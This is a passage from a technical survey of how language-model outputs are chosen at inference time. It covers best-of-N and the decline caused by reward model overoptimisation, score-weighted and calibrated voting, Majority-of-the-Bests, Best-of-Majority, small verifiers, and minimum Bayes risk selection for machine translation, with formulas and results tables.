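Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) saw this decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to predict whether a solution was correct and used it to choose among many solutions. Accuracy improved up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the scorer. A vote among the top-ranked solutions did better than taking only the highest-ranked one. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five out of 100 and about 30 out of 3,200.

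Gao and colleagues studied the decline systematically a year later. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large one, then used the small models to select answers and the large one to score the selected answers.

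To compare different amounts of selection, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs depart from the model's own distribution. For each selected output, take the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made it, and average the results. An output at position $u$ in the score ranking becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as probable under best-of-N, and the average logarithm of that factor is

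$$D_N = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives a divergence of 1.2 at $N = 8$, 4.5 at $N = 256$ and about 10 at $N = 60{,}000$. Tied scores can make the true divergence smaller, so Wahi presents it as an upper bound. The divergence is always at most $\log N$.

With $d = \sqrt{D_N}$, the true reward in the experiments of Gao and colleagues followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proposes this form based on data from up to 1,000 candidates and then tests it successfully on up to 60,000. It attributes the gap between $\alpha$ and the slope of the scorer's own rewards to ordinary noise, and most of the $\beta$ term to outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may keep rewarding length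 far beyond the point where it helps.

### How far selection can move

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is never more than $N$, so best-of-N makes no output more than $N$ times as probable as it is in a single sample, and it returns only texts that the model could already have written. If one output in a million contains some dangerous exploit, best-of-256 returns such an output at most about once in 3,900 requests. Further training can exceed this limit and make a very rare behaviour common.

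But a small divergence doesn't guarantee good results. Always returning one of the flawed outputs in the 1% example requires a divergence of only $\log 100$, or 4.6. Best-of-256 has nearly the same divergence, whether it chooses excellent answers or flawed ones. Wahi points out more generally that harm depends on where the scoring errors lie, which can't be determined from the divergence alone.

A better scorer delays the turning point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with up to 8,192 candidates, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true reward. Its scorers had 0.6 to 4 billion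 parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. At the best $N$, the true reward from best-of-N grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

That is slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Their theoretical model also puts a ceiling on the gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2\rho M)\}}$$

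Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward, $D$ is the allowed divergence and $\rho$ is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Since $D$ grows like $\log N$, the ceiling stops rising once $N$ is roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that point, searching further gains nothing more from the scorer's training data and may exploit the scorer's errors. The exact shape of the growth is less certain, because a plain $\log M$ fits almost as well for the smallest scorer.

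### The worst case for best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what any selection rule can guarantee when it has only an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on two quantities. One is the scorer's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, averaged over the model's own outputs. The other measures how hard good outputs are to sample:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^{*}}\left[\frac{p^{*}(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

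Here $p$ is the model's distribution and $p^*$ is the distribution we want. If $p^*$ keeps only the correct outputs, in the same proportions as the model, and the model is correct with probability $q$, then $C = 1/q$. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts has $C = 100$. Huang and colleagues call $C$ a coverage coefficient, but it differs from coverage in the pass@N sense, and a large value is bad.

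No rule can avoid a loss of at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on every problem. For best-of-N, the loss is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as more samples bring in good outputs. The second grows, because more samples also bring in outputs that the scorer badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth is real: there are problems on which best-of-N loses at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$.

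A short calculation makes the square root plausible. If all the error falls on a fraction $1/N$ of the outputs, a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ allows an error of $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ on each of them. A sample of $N$ will contain at least one of these outputs about 63% of the time, and best-of-N may well choose it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $N = 100$, a scorer that looks accurate on average could be wrong by 0.5 on one output in a hundred.

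Choosing the best possible $N$ for each problem doesn't fully solve this. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N may still lose about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ where a better rule would lose about $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, those losses are 0.046 and 0.01. These are worst cases, and the errors of real reward models may not be concentrated in such a harmful way. Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ also matches the better rate if no good output is much rarer under the model than under $p^*$. Huang and colleagues suspect that this holds when the reward is whether the final answer is right.

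They propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, which doesn't always take the top score. It gives each candidate the weight

$$w_i = \max\left\{\frac{R(x, y_i) - \lambda}{\gamma},\ 0\right\}$$

and sets the threshold $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. It then accepts or rejects candidates at random, with acceptance more likely for larger weights, and returns the first one it accepts. The setting $\gamma$ controls how cautious the rule is.

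In the arithmetic example, the six candidates had rewards from 0.35 to 0.81. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.55. If the chances are exactly proportional to the weights, candidate 4, which best-of-N always returns, is chosen 44% of the time. One of the three candidates that answer 12 is chosen the other 56% of the time, and the two lowest-scoring candidates are never chosen. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.1$ makes no output more than about ten times as probable as before. An output with the 1% flaw would therefore be chosen at most about 10% of the time, however many samples are drawn.

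The experiments compared the two rules using four reward models and Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Best-of-N chose among 8,192 candidates. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over a single sample.

| Task and rule | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
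| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-N did worse than a single sample on GSM8K and on the MMLU questions in mathematics and chemistry. With the 3B Llama scorer, it did very slightly better than the pessimistic rule on all three tasks. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points elsewhere. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues reported that rule's results at its best value of $\gamma$ but kept best-of-N at 8,192 candidates, even where fewer would have worked better. The quality of the scorer mattered far more than the choice between these two rules.

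### Measurements from 2026

Results from recent experiments differ on how common the decline is. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were better than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One scorer, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. For three others, any selection was harmful on the code task, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. These three included Nvidia's Nemotron, despite its 340 billion parameters.

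The same paper tested four reward models on mathematics with up to 256 answers per problem. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically reliable decline. When they saw only the answer, one did best with 4 answers per problem and had lost 6 points by 256. Removing the question also changed the input format, and further tests suggested that this change was an important reason for the decline.

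Overoptimisation also occurs in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. As $N$ grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates with scores that were too high. With 75 candidates, choosing at random but giving higher-scored candidates a greater chance helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of safety constraints.

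In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found much larger declines in text and also tried selecting the most familiar candidate. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each response, using ordinary responses from the generator, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to GSM8K training questions. The network predicts well for responses like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. They then selected candidates by reward, by low prediction error, or by a combination of the two. The table shows accuracy at the best number of candidates and at 512.

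| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Familiarity | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the answer with the highest reward was almost never correct. Choosing by familiarity alone beat choosing by reward alone on all three benchmarks. Adding reward to familiarity helped on GSM8K but hurt on the two harder benchmarks, where the reward model was less reliable.

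Part of this advantage may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a set form, and in the paper's examples the familiar response follows that form while the highly rated wrong one doesn't. The reward model, OASST, was also weak, and did worst of the scorers in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Gui and colleagues may have found no clear decline on GSM8K because they used better scorers, at least two of which had 4 billion parameters or more.

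## Votes weighted by scores

The simplest way to combine votes and scores is to add up the rewards behind each answer, as in the arithmetic example. A candidate with a reward of 0.8 then counts exactly as much as two candidates with rewards of 0.4, but there is no particular reason why it should. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive how much each candidate should count under some simplifying assumptions.

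### The best weight for each vote

Suppose the candidates reach $m$ different answers, one of which is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before we see the votes or scores. The model gives the correct answer with probability $q$ and each wrong answer with probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$. The scorer gives a correct solution the score $r$ with probability $f_1(r)$, and a wrong solution the same score with probability $f_0(r)$. All candidates and scores are independent once we know which answer is correct.

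Now take one answer, $a$, and suppose it is the correct one. Every candidate that reached $a$ is then correct and every other candidate is wrong. With $a_i$ for the answer of candidate $i$ and $r_i$ for its score, the log-probability of everything we observed is

$$\sum_{i:\, a_i = a} \left[\log q + \log f_1(r_i)\right] + \sum_{i:\, a_i \neq a} \left[\log \frac{1-q}{m-1} + \log f_0(r_i)\right]$$

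The best guess is the answer that makes this largest. To simplify it, subtract the total we would get by treating every candidate as wrong. That total is the same whichever answer we are considering, so subtracting it doesn't change the winner. The candidates that did not reach $a$ cancel out, which leaves

$$W(a) = \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} \left[\log \frac{f_1(r_i)}{f_0(r_i)} + \log \frac{q(m-1)}{1-q}\right]$$

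This is a weighted vote. The first term depends on the score through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the scorer gives that score to correct solutions as to wrong ones. The second term is the same for every candidate and depends on how good the model is at the question. If the scores carry no information, every likelihood ratio is 1 and only the second term is left. The rule is then a plain majority vote, provided that term is positive.

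### One high score against three votes

Suppose three candidates answer 12, one answers 15 and one answers 9, so $m = 3$. The scorer assigns a likelihood ratio of $L$ to the candidate that answers 15 and a ratio of 1 to each of the others.

If the model is right 40% of the time, the second term is $\log(0.4 \times 2 / 0.6)$, or 0.29. The three votes for 12 are worth 0.86 together. The single vote for 15 is worth $\log L + 0.29$, so it wins if $L$ is above $(4/3)^2$, or about 1.8, which will often happen even with a mediocre scorer.

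If the model is right 70% of the time, each neutral vote has a weight of 1.54, and $L$ must exceed $(14/3)^2$, or about 22. The scorer would have to give that score to correct solutions about 22 times as often as to wrong ones. In general, overturning a lead of $d$ votes requires a likelihood ratio above $(q(m-1)/(1-q))^d$, so a five-vote lead at 70% accuracy would require a ratio of about 2,200. A plain vote is therefore hard to beat when the model is good and the scorer is weak. The Qwen results are consistent with this, because the same outcome model gained less over the vote as the generators improved.

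The second term is negative when $q(m-1) < 1-q$, or $q < 1/m$. With three answers and $q = 0.25$, each wrong answer has probability 0.375, so the model gives the correct answer least often. Each neutral vote then counts against its answer, with a weight of −0.41. At $q = 1/3$, the second term is zero and only the scores matter.

A low score can make a vote negative too. If a reward of $r$ corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $r/(1-r)$ and $q$ is 0.4, then among the six original candidates, the answer 12 gets 2.86, 15 gets 1.62 and 9 gets −0.33. The second solution ending in 15 has a reward of 0.40 and a weight of −0.12, so it slightly lowers the total for 15. If we added up the rewards instead, that solution would raise the total for 15 by 0.40.

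### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that if you know the correct answer, seeing one mistake tells you nothing about what the next mistake will be. A language model writes each sample without seeing the others, but this kind of independence isn't enough, because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Whatever makes one solution go wrong can easily make another go wrong in the same way.

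The second term can be much too large when some wrong answers are more common than others. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its samples contain ten different answers. Under the theorem, each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by $0.4 \times 9 / 0.6 = 6$. But if half of the wrong solutions share one answer, that answer has a probability of 30%, and a vote for the correct answer should multiply its odds against the shared one by only $0.4/0.3$, or about 1.3. If the shared answer is more common than the correct one, extra votes raise the odds that the rule assigns to the wrong answer. The number of distinct answers, $m$, is also unreliable, because a few one-off mistakes increase it and therefore the weight of every vote.

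The scores have a similar problem. The theorem assumes that each score depends only on whether the solution is correct, but a scorer that gives a high score to a persuasive mistake will probably do so again. Ten solutions with the same mistake then count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a simplification.

One of their experiments removed the problem with the scores by replacing the real scores with artificial ones. These were drawn at random from one distribution for correct solutions and another for wrong ones, and both distributions were the same for every question. Estimating the theorem's weights directly then gave 57.1% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for summed scores, 53.3% for the plain vote and 52.1% for best-of-N. The answers still came from real models, so their errors were presumably as uneven as usual. With real scorers,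 the same direct estimate usually did worse than cruder formulas.

### Learning the weights from solved problems

The main experiment paired each of five generators (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) with each of seven process reward models. For each of the 35 pairs, the team used problems with known answers to learn how much a score should count. They used 1,000 such problems with 32 solutions each for MATH, and 100 problems with 112 solutions each for MATH500.

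The direct method estimates $f_1$, $f_0$ and $q$ and puts them into the theorem. A simpler method uses the weight

$$w(r) = \log\frac{r}{1-r} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

which is zero at $r = b$ and negative below it. The only thing to learn is $b$, by trying different values and keeping the one that gets the most practice problems right. A third method uses $r - b$. Here the search also allowed negative values of $b$, which would have made every weight positive, but the best value was above zero for every generator. The theorem's own weights, calculated with the correct answers in hand, were often strongly negative for low scores as well. Their shape also varied a lot from one pair of models to another.

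The table shows accuracy on MATH, averaged over the five generators, for the five scorers with detailed results. "Calibrated" is the logarithmic formula.

| Scorer | Best-of-N | Plain vote | Summed scores | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K, 7B | 52.7 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen-PRM, 7B | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama3.1-Mistral, 8B | 58.3 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama3.1-DS, 8B | 58.9 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
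| Skywork-PRM, 1.5B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

A plain vote doesn't use the scorer, so the 59.2 in the last row suggests that some of that row's solutions came from a different batch. Comparisons within each row should still be fair. Calibrated voting came first in every row. With the weakest scorer it gained almost nothing over the plain vote, as the theorem would predict, and with the Skywork scorer it barely beat best-of-N.

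The gains were smaller on MATH500, where calibrated voting beat summed scores by at most 2.4 points and lost to them by 0.1 with the weakest scorer. Averaged over all pairs, though, calibrated voting overtook summed scores with only 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH500. If computation is proportional to the number of solutions, that means about 12 solutions instead of 32 on MATH, and 24 instead of 112 on MATH500. A small gain in accuracy can save this much computation because accuracy rises so slowly at large $N$ that achieving the same gain by sampling takes many extra solutions.

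The direct method did worse mainly because $q$ is hard to estimate for a single question. With most scorers, the estimate was off by more than 0.2 on average. In the example with three answers, going from $q = 0.4$ to $q = 0.6$ raises the required likelihood ratio from 1.8 to 9, so an error that large can easily change the winner. With the Qwen-PRM scorer, supplying the true $q$ for each question raised the direct method's accuracy from 58.5% to 62.4%, and also supplying each question's own score distributions raised it to 65.8%. Both gains depend on knowing the correct answers to the test questions, so they show the room for improvement rather than what is achievable in practice. The team tried and failed to train a model to predict the right weights for each question.

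Calibration seems to carry over between subjects. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, weights learned on one subject and tested on the others averaged 58.2% accuracy, against 57.6% for summed scores and 54.4% for the plain vote. The method can also use a generator's confidence in its own solutions. On MATH500, picking the most confident solution gave 36.7% accuracy, while the plain vote gave 61.3% and a calibrated vote gave 62.0%.

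### Majority-of-the-Bests

Calibration needs solved problems and a scorer whose scores are roughly comparable across questions. Rakhsha and colleagues propose a method called Majority-of-the-Bests that needs neither. It starts from the fact that best-of-N is random, since the highest-scoring candidate in a new set may have a different answer. They tested best-of-64 on 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, and its chance of getting the right answer was between 10% and 90% on about 175 of them.

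If best-of-N is right 60% of the time on some question, the correct answer is its most common result. Running it many times and taking a vote would then almost always give the correct answer. But many runs need many samples. With 64 candidates you could make eight groups of eight, take the best of each group and get only eight votes. Majority-of-the-Bests reuses the candidates instead:

1. Sample $N$ candidates and score them all.
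2. Draw $n$ of them at random, with replacement, where $n$ is smaller than $N$.
3. Record the final answer of the highest-scoring candidate in this subset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000, and return the answer recorded most often.

The repetitions are cheap because they involve no new text, and a formula can replace them altogether. Rank the candidates by score from 1 (lowest) to $N$ (highest). The candidate with rank $j$ wins a subset if every draw has rank $j$ or lower and at least one draw is that candidate, which has probability

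$$\left(\frac{j}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{N}\right)^n$$

Adding these probabilities for each answer gives the exact result. So this is also a weighted vote, with weights that are never negative and depend only on the ranking of the scores. For the six arithmetic candidates, the chance that each answer wins a subset is as follows.

| Subset size | 12 | 15 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
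| 2 | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 54% | 45% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | 0.0% |

With subsets of one, the method is a plain vote. As the subsets grow, it turns into best-of-N, and in this example the winner changes from 12 to 15 at a subset size of four. The subset size $n$ must therefore be well below the number of candidates $N$. When $n = N$, the top-scoring candidate appears in at least 63% of the subsets and wins each of them, so its answer always wins overall. With 128 candidates and subsets of 11, it appears in only about 8%.

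Rakhsha and colleagues recommend either setting $n = \sqrt{N}$ or choosing $n$ automatically. The automatic method tries a series of values of $n$, each three quarters of the previous one, and looks for the point where changing $n$ affects the results least. Both methods came close to the best possible choice of $n$.

Taking the most common result can also do harm. Consider a true-or-false question that the generator gets right 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for correct solutions, 0 for wrong ones, and random noise on top that follows an exponential distribution with mean $\beta$. With unlimited samples, best-of-N is right with probability

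$$\frac{0.3\, e^{1/\beta}}{0.7 + 0.3\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is 54%, so Majority-of-the-Bests is always right, while a plain vote is always wrong. At $\beta = 2$ it is 41%, so Majority-of-the-Bests is always wrong too, while best-of-N would be right some of the time. Using smaller subsets also hurts accuracy, mostly on questions where the generator is rarely right but the scorer is accurate, because each extra candidate helps best-of-N a lot on those questions.

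The experiments covered five benchmarks, three generators and two reward models, with 128 candidates per question. The paper reports that Majority-of-the-Bests improved on best-of-N in 25 of these 30 setups, though its tables show 23 gains, two ties and five losses of less than one point. The ties and losses were all on the two easiest benchmarks, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The largest gain was on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B, from 51.6% to 62.9%. Majority-of-the-Bests also beat the plain vote in all 30 setups.

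Summed rewards came closer to Majority-of-the-Bests in some setups, and tied with it in that MATH500 case, but failed badly in others. On CommonsenseQA with Llama-3.1-8B, summing the rewards from one reward model, GRM, gave 36.4%, compared with 75.8% for the plain vote. A likely reason is that GRM's rewards can be negative, so an answer that appears often can end up with a large negative total. Best-of-N and Majority-of-the-Bests don't have this problem because they use only the ranking of the rewards, which stays the same if a constant is added to all of them. With a more recent reward model, Skywork-V2, summed rewards did better than Majority-of-the-Bests in 5 of 15 setups.

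### Choosing only among frequent answers

Another way to combine votes and scores is to use the vote as a filter. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) discards every answer that appears too rarely, then picks the highest-scoring one remaining. This removes the rare, badly overrated outputs that cause overoptimisation.

It also gives a better worst-case guarantee. Let $\varepsilon^2$ again be the scorer's mean squared error. An answer with probability $p$ and scoring error $e$ contributes $p e^2$ to that mean, so $e$ can be at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$. If the correct answer has probability $q$ and the filter removes everything much rarer, no remaining answer can have an error much above $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $q = 0.1$, this limit is 0.16 and doesn't depend on how many samples we draw. The possible loss from best-of-N keeps growing with $N$.

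Di and colleagues also allow the rule to submit $k$ answers and count it as successful if any of them is right. The worst-case loss is then roughly

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{qk}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the scoring error on the correct answer itself. They prove that no rule can do better than this by more than a constant factor. The number of samples needed is roughly $1/q$, and drawing more does no harm. In their experiments on mathematics problems, Best-of-Majority did better than both voting and best-of-N.

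They also prove that a weighted vote can fail even when the scorer is perfect. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 1 and a probability of 20%, and a wrong answer has a score of 0.5 and a probability of 80%. When the scores are summed, the wrong answer's total is twice the correct answer's. This is consistent with the theorem of Kuang and colleagues because the example uses a fixed weight for each score. Under the theorem, a score that only correct solutions receive has an infinite likelihood ratio, so a single candidate with that score would outweigh any number of votes for the wrong answer.

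The filter throws out the correct answer if the threshold is too high. The right threshold depends on how often the model gives the correct answer, which nobody knows in advance for a new question.

### Small verifiers for reasoning models

Combining votes with scores also works for models that produce long reasoning. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, had already found that voting improved the results of their process reward model, but they used fairly ordinary generators. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, generated solutions with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They scored them with a discriminative verifier of only 1.5 billion parameters, a model that reads a solution and outputs only a number. The verifier saw the final write-up of each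 solution but not the long reasoning before it.

They tested summed scores and a second hybrid called pessimistic verification. The second rule takes the average score of the $n_a$ candidates that reached an answer and subtracts a penalty for having few of them:

$$\bar{r}_a - \alpha\, \frac{\log N}{n_a + 1}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, only the average score counts, and with a very large $\alpha$ the rule becomes a plain vote. They used $\alpha = 0.5$. The table shows accuracy with 32 candidates.

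| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Plain vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Summed scores | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N did worse than the vote on all three mathematics tests, but hybrids that combined the vote with the same scores did better than the vote alone. The gains are only 0.5 to 2.5 points, and 2.5 points on an AIME is less than one problem on average. But the hybrids beat the vote on all four tests, including the science questions in GPQA, even though the verifier was trained only on mathematics.

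The hybrids also need little extra computation. Scoring 32 solutions added about 2% and took 1.7 seconds, compared with 24 minutes to generate them. A generative verifier, which writes out a critique of each solution, used more computation to check the solutions once than the generator had used to write them. On AIME 2025, it outperformed the hybrids only when given a large amount of computation. Montgomery and colleagues found that smaller amounts were better used to generate extra candidates.

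### How the number of samples changes the balance

A vote helps little when there are very few candidates. With only two, either they agree or the vote is tied. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compares the rules at several sample sizes. Its reward models learned from experts' worked solutions to tell sound reasoning from unsound. The table shows the gain in percentage points over a random pick, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with a reward model trained to score only the end of each solution.

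| Candidates | Plain vote | Highest reward | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

The last two columns are equal at two candidates because, when the answers differ, the one with the higher reward also has the higher total. With three or more candidates, the weighted vote does better than both other rules. The plain vote overtakes choosing the highest reward at five candidates.

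Fanconi and colleagues repeated the comparison for 18 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark, using GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. With two candidates, choosing by reward beat the plain vote in all 18. With 16 candidates, the plain vote beat choosing by reward in 13, and the weighted vote beat choosing by reward in 17. Most of the benefit with 16 candidates came from the votes rather than the weights, but the weighted vote still beat the plain one in 15 combinations, by 0.1 to 2.2 points.

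## Consensus translations and how human raters judged them

A translation has no final answer that a vote could count, and a model may spread its probability over thousands of acceptable wordings of a single sentence. Returning the most probable wording can produce a very bad translation.

### When the most probable translation is empty

Translation systems have traditionally used beam search, which builds a translation token by token and keeps only a few of the most probable partial versions at each step. It can therefore miss the most probable complete translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search that was guaranteed to find it. Each extra token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than a complete one it had found. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences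 with an English-to-German model.

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words at all. This share rose with sentence length, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty. On BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, beam search scored 30.3, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. Beam search did better because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

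An empty translation can be the most probable output because it has only one form, while good translations split their probability among many wordings. Suppose 60 good translations of a sentence share a total probability of 97% equally, and the empty one has 3%. Each good translation has about 1.6%, so the empty one is nearly twice as probable as any of them. A random sample is still a good translation 97% of the time.

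Eikema and Aziz (2020) showed in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that real models resemble this example. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On test sentences, the distinct translations in these samples covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability for German, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. The empty translation appeared for only 3% to 33% of the sentences, depending on the languages, and then usually just once in the 1,000 samples. They concluded that the most probable translation is close to arbitrary, and that a selection rule should use the whole distribution.

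### How little noise it takes

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious fault in the models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model would have the same problem if its training data contained a little noise. Take a short sentence with 20 equally good translations, and suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples have one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\varepsilon/10$. The bad outputs are more probable if

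$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{20}, \quad \text{that is, if } \varepsilon > \frac{1}{3}$$

A short sentence can therefore tolerate far more noise than a longer text. If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, the threshold drops to about $10/2^{100}$, or $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. One bad example in a trillion would then be more than enough to make a bad output the most probable one, although it would appear only once in a trillion random samples.

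Their measurements fit this explanation. In a Chinese–English model, the probability of the empty translation fell as sentences got longer, but it was more often the most probable translation. This happens if the number of good translations grows faster than the probability of the empty one shrinks. When Yoshida and colleagues searched only among translations of one fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the most probable ones were nearly always fluent and relevant if the length was enough for a full sentence. Similarly, Stahlberg and Byrne found that on about half of their sentences, exact search limited to the length of the human translation scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

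So the most probable translation can be good if the search excludes the known kinds of bad output. *Making the Most of your Model* favours exploring this approach, while agreeing with Eikema and Aziz that the unrestricted search is a poor way to choose. But it is hard to know what to exclude. Besides empty outputs, the search would have to exclude repetitions of the prompt, which Yoshida and colleagues found were often the most probable reply of LLaMA-7B, a general language model from Meta. Fixing the output length doesn't prevent these repetitions.

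### Picking the central translation

Minimum Bayes risk selection returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the others, and does not require a list of bad outputs. Suppose a model translates a German sentence saying that a shop is closed on Mondays. The table shows four candidates and their similarity, measured as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. An empty text counts as fully similar to itself.

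| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The shop is closed on Mondays | 1 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 2. The shop does not open on Mondays | 0.62 | 1 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3. The shop is open on Mondays | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 4. (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The empty candidate comes last by a wide margin, even if the model assigns it the highest probability. But candidate 3 wins, even though it is a wrong translation, because it shares "is" with candidate 1 and "open" with candidate 2, which are both correct but use different words. A utility function that measured similarity in meaning would avoid this mistake. If it gave candidates 1 and 2 a similarity of 0.95, candidates 1 and 3 0.45, and candidates 2 and 3 0.40, the averages would be 0.60, 0.59 and 0.46, and candidate 1 would win.

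In early experiments, Eikema and Aziz used minimum Bayes risk selection to choose among 30 samples, comparing them with METEOR, a measure based mainly on matching words. For Nepali and Sinhala, the chosen translations averaged 26.0, against 24.3 for beam search. For German, beam search scored higher, 37.1 to 34.4. METEOR was also the test score, so the comparison favoured minimum Bayes risk selection.

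Researchers later switched to learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT. These are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a translation, using a human translation, called a reference, for comparison. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022) explains that these metrics match human judgements more closely than word overlap does. Minimum Bayes risk selection uses the other candidates in place of the reference.

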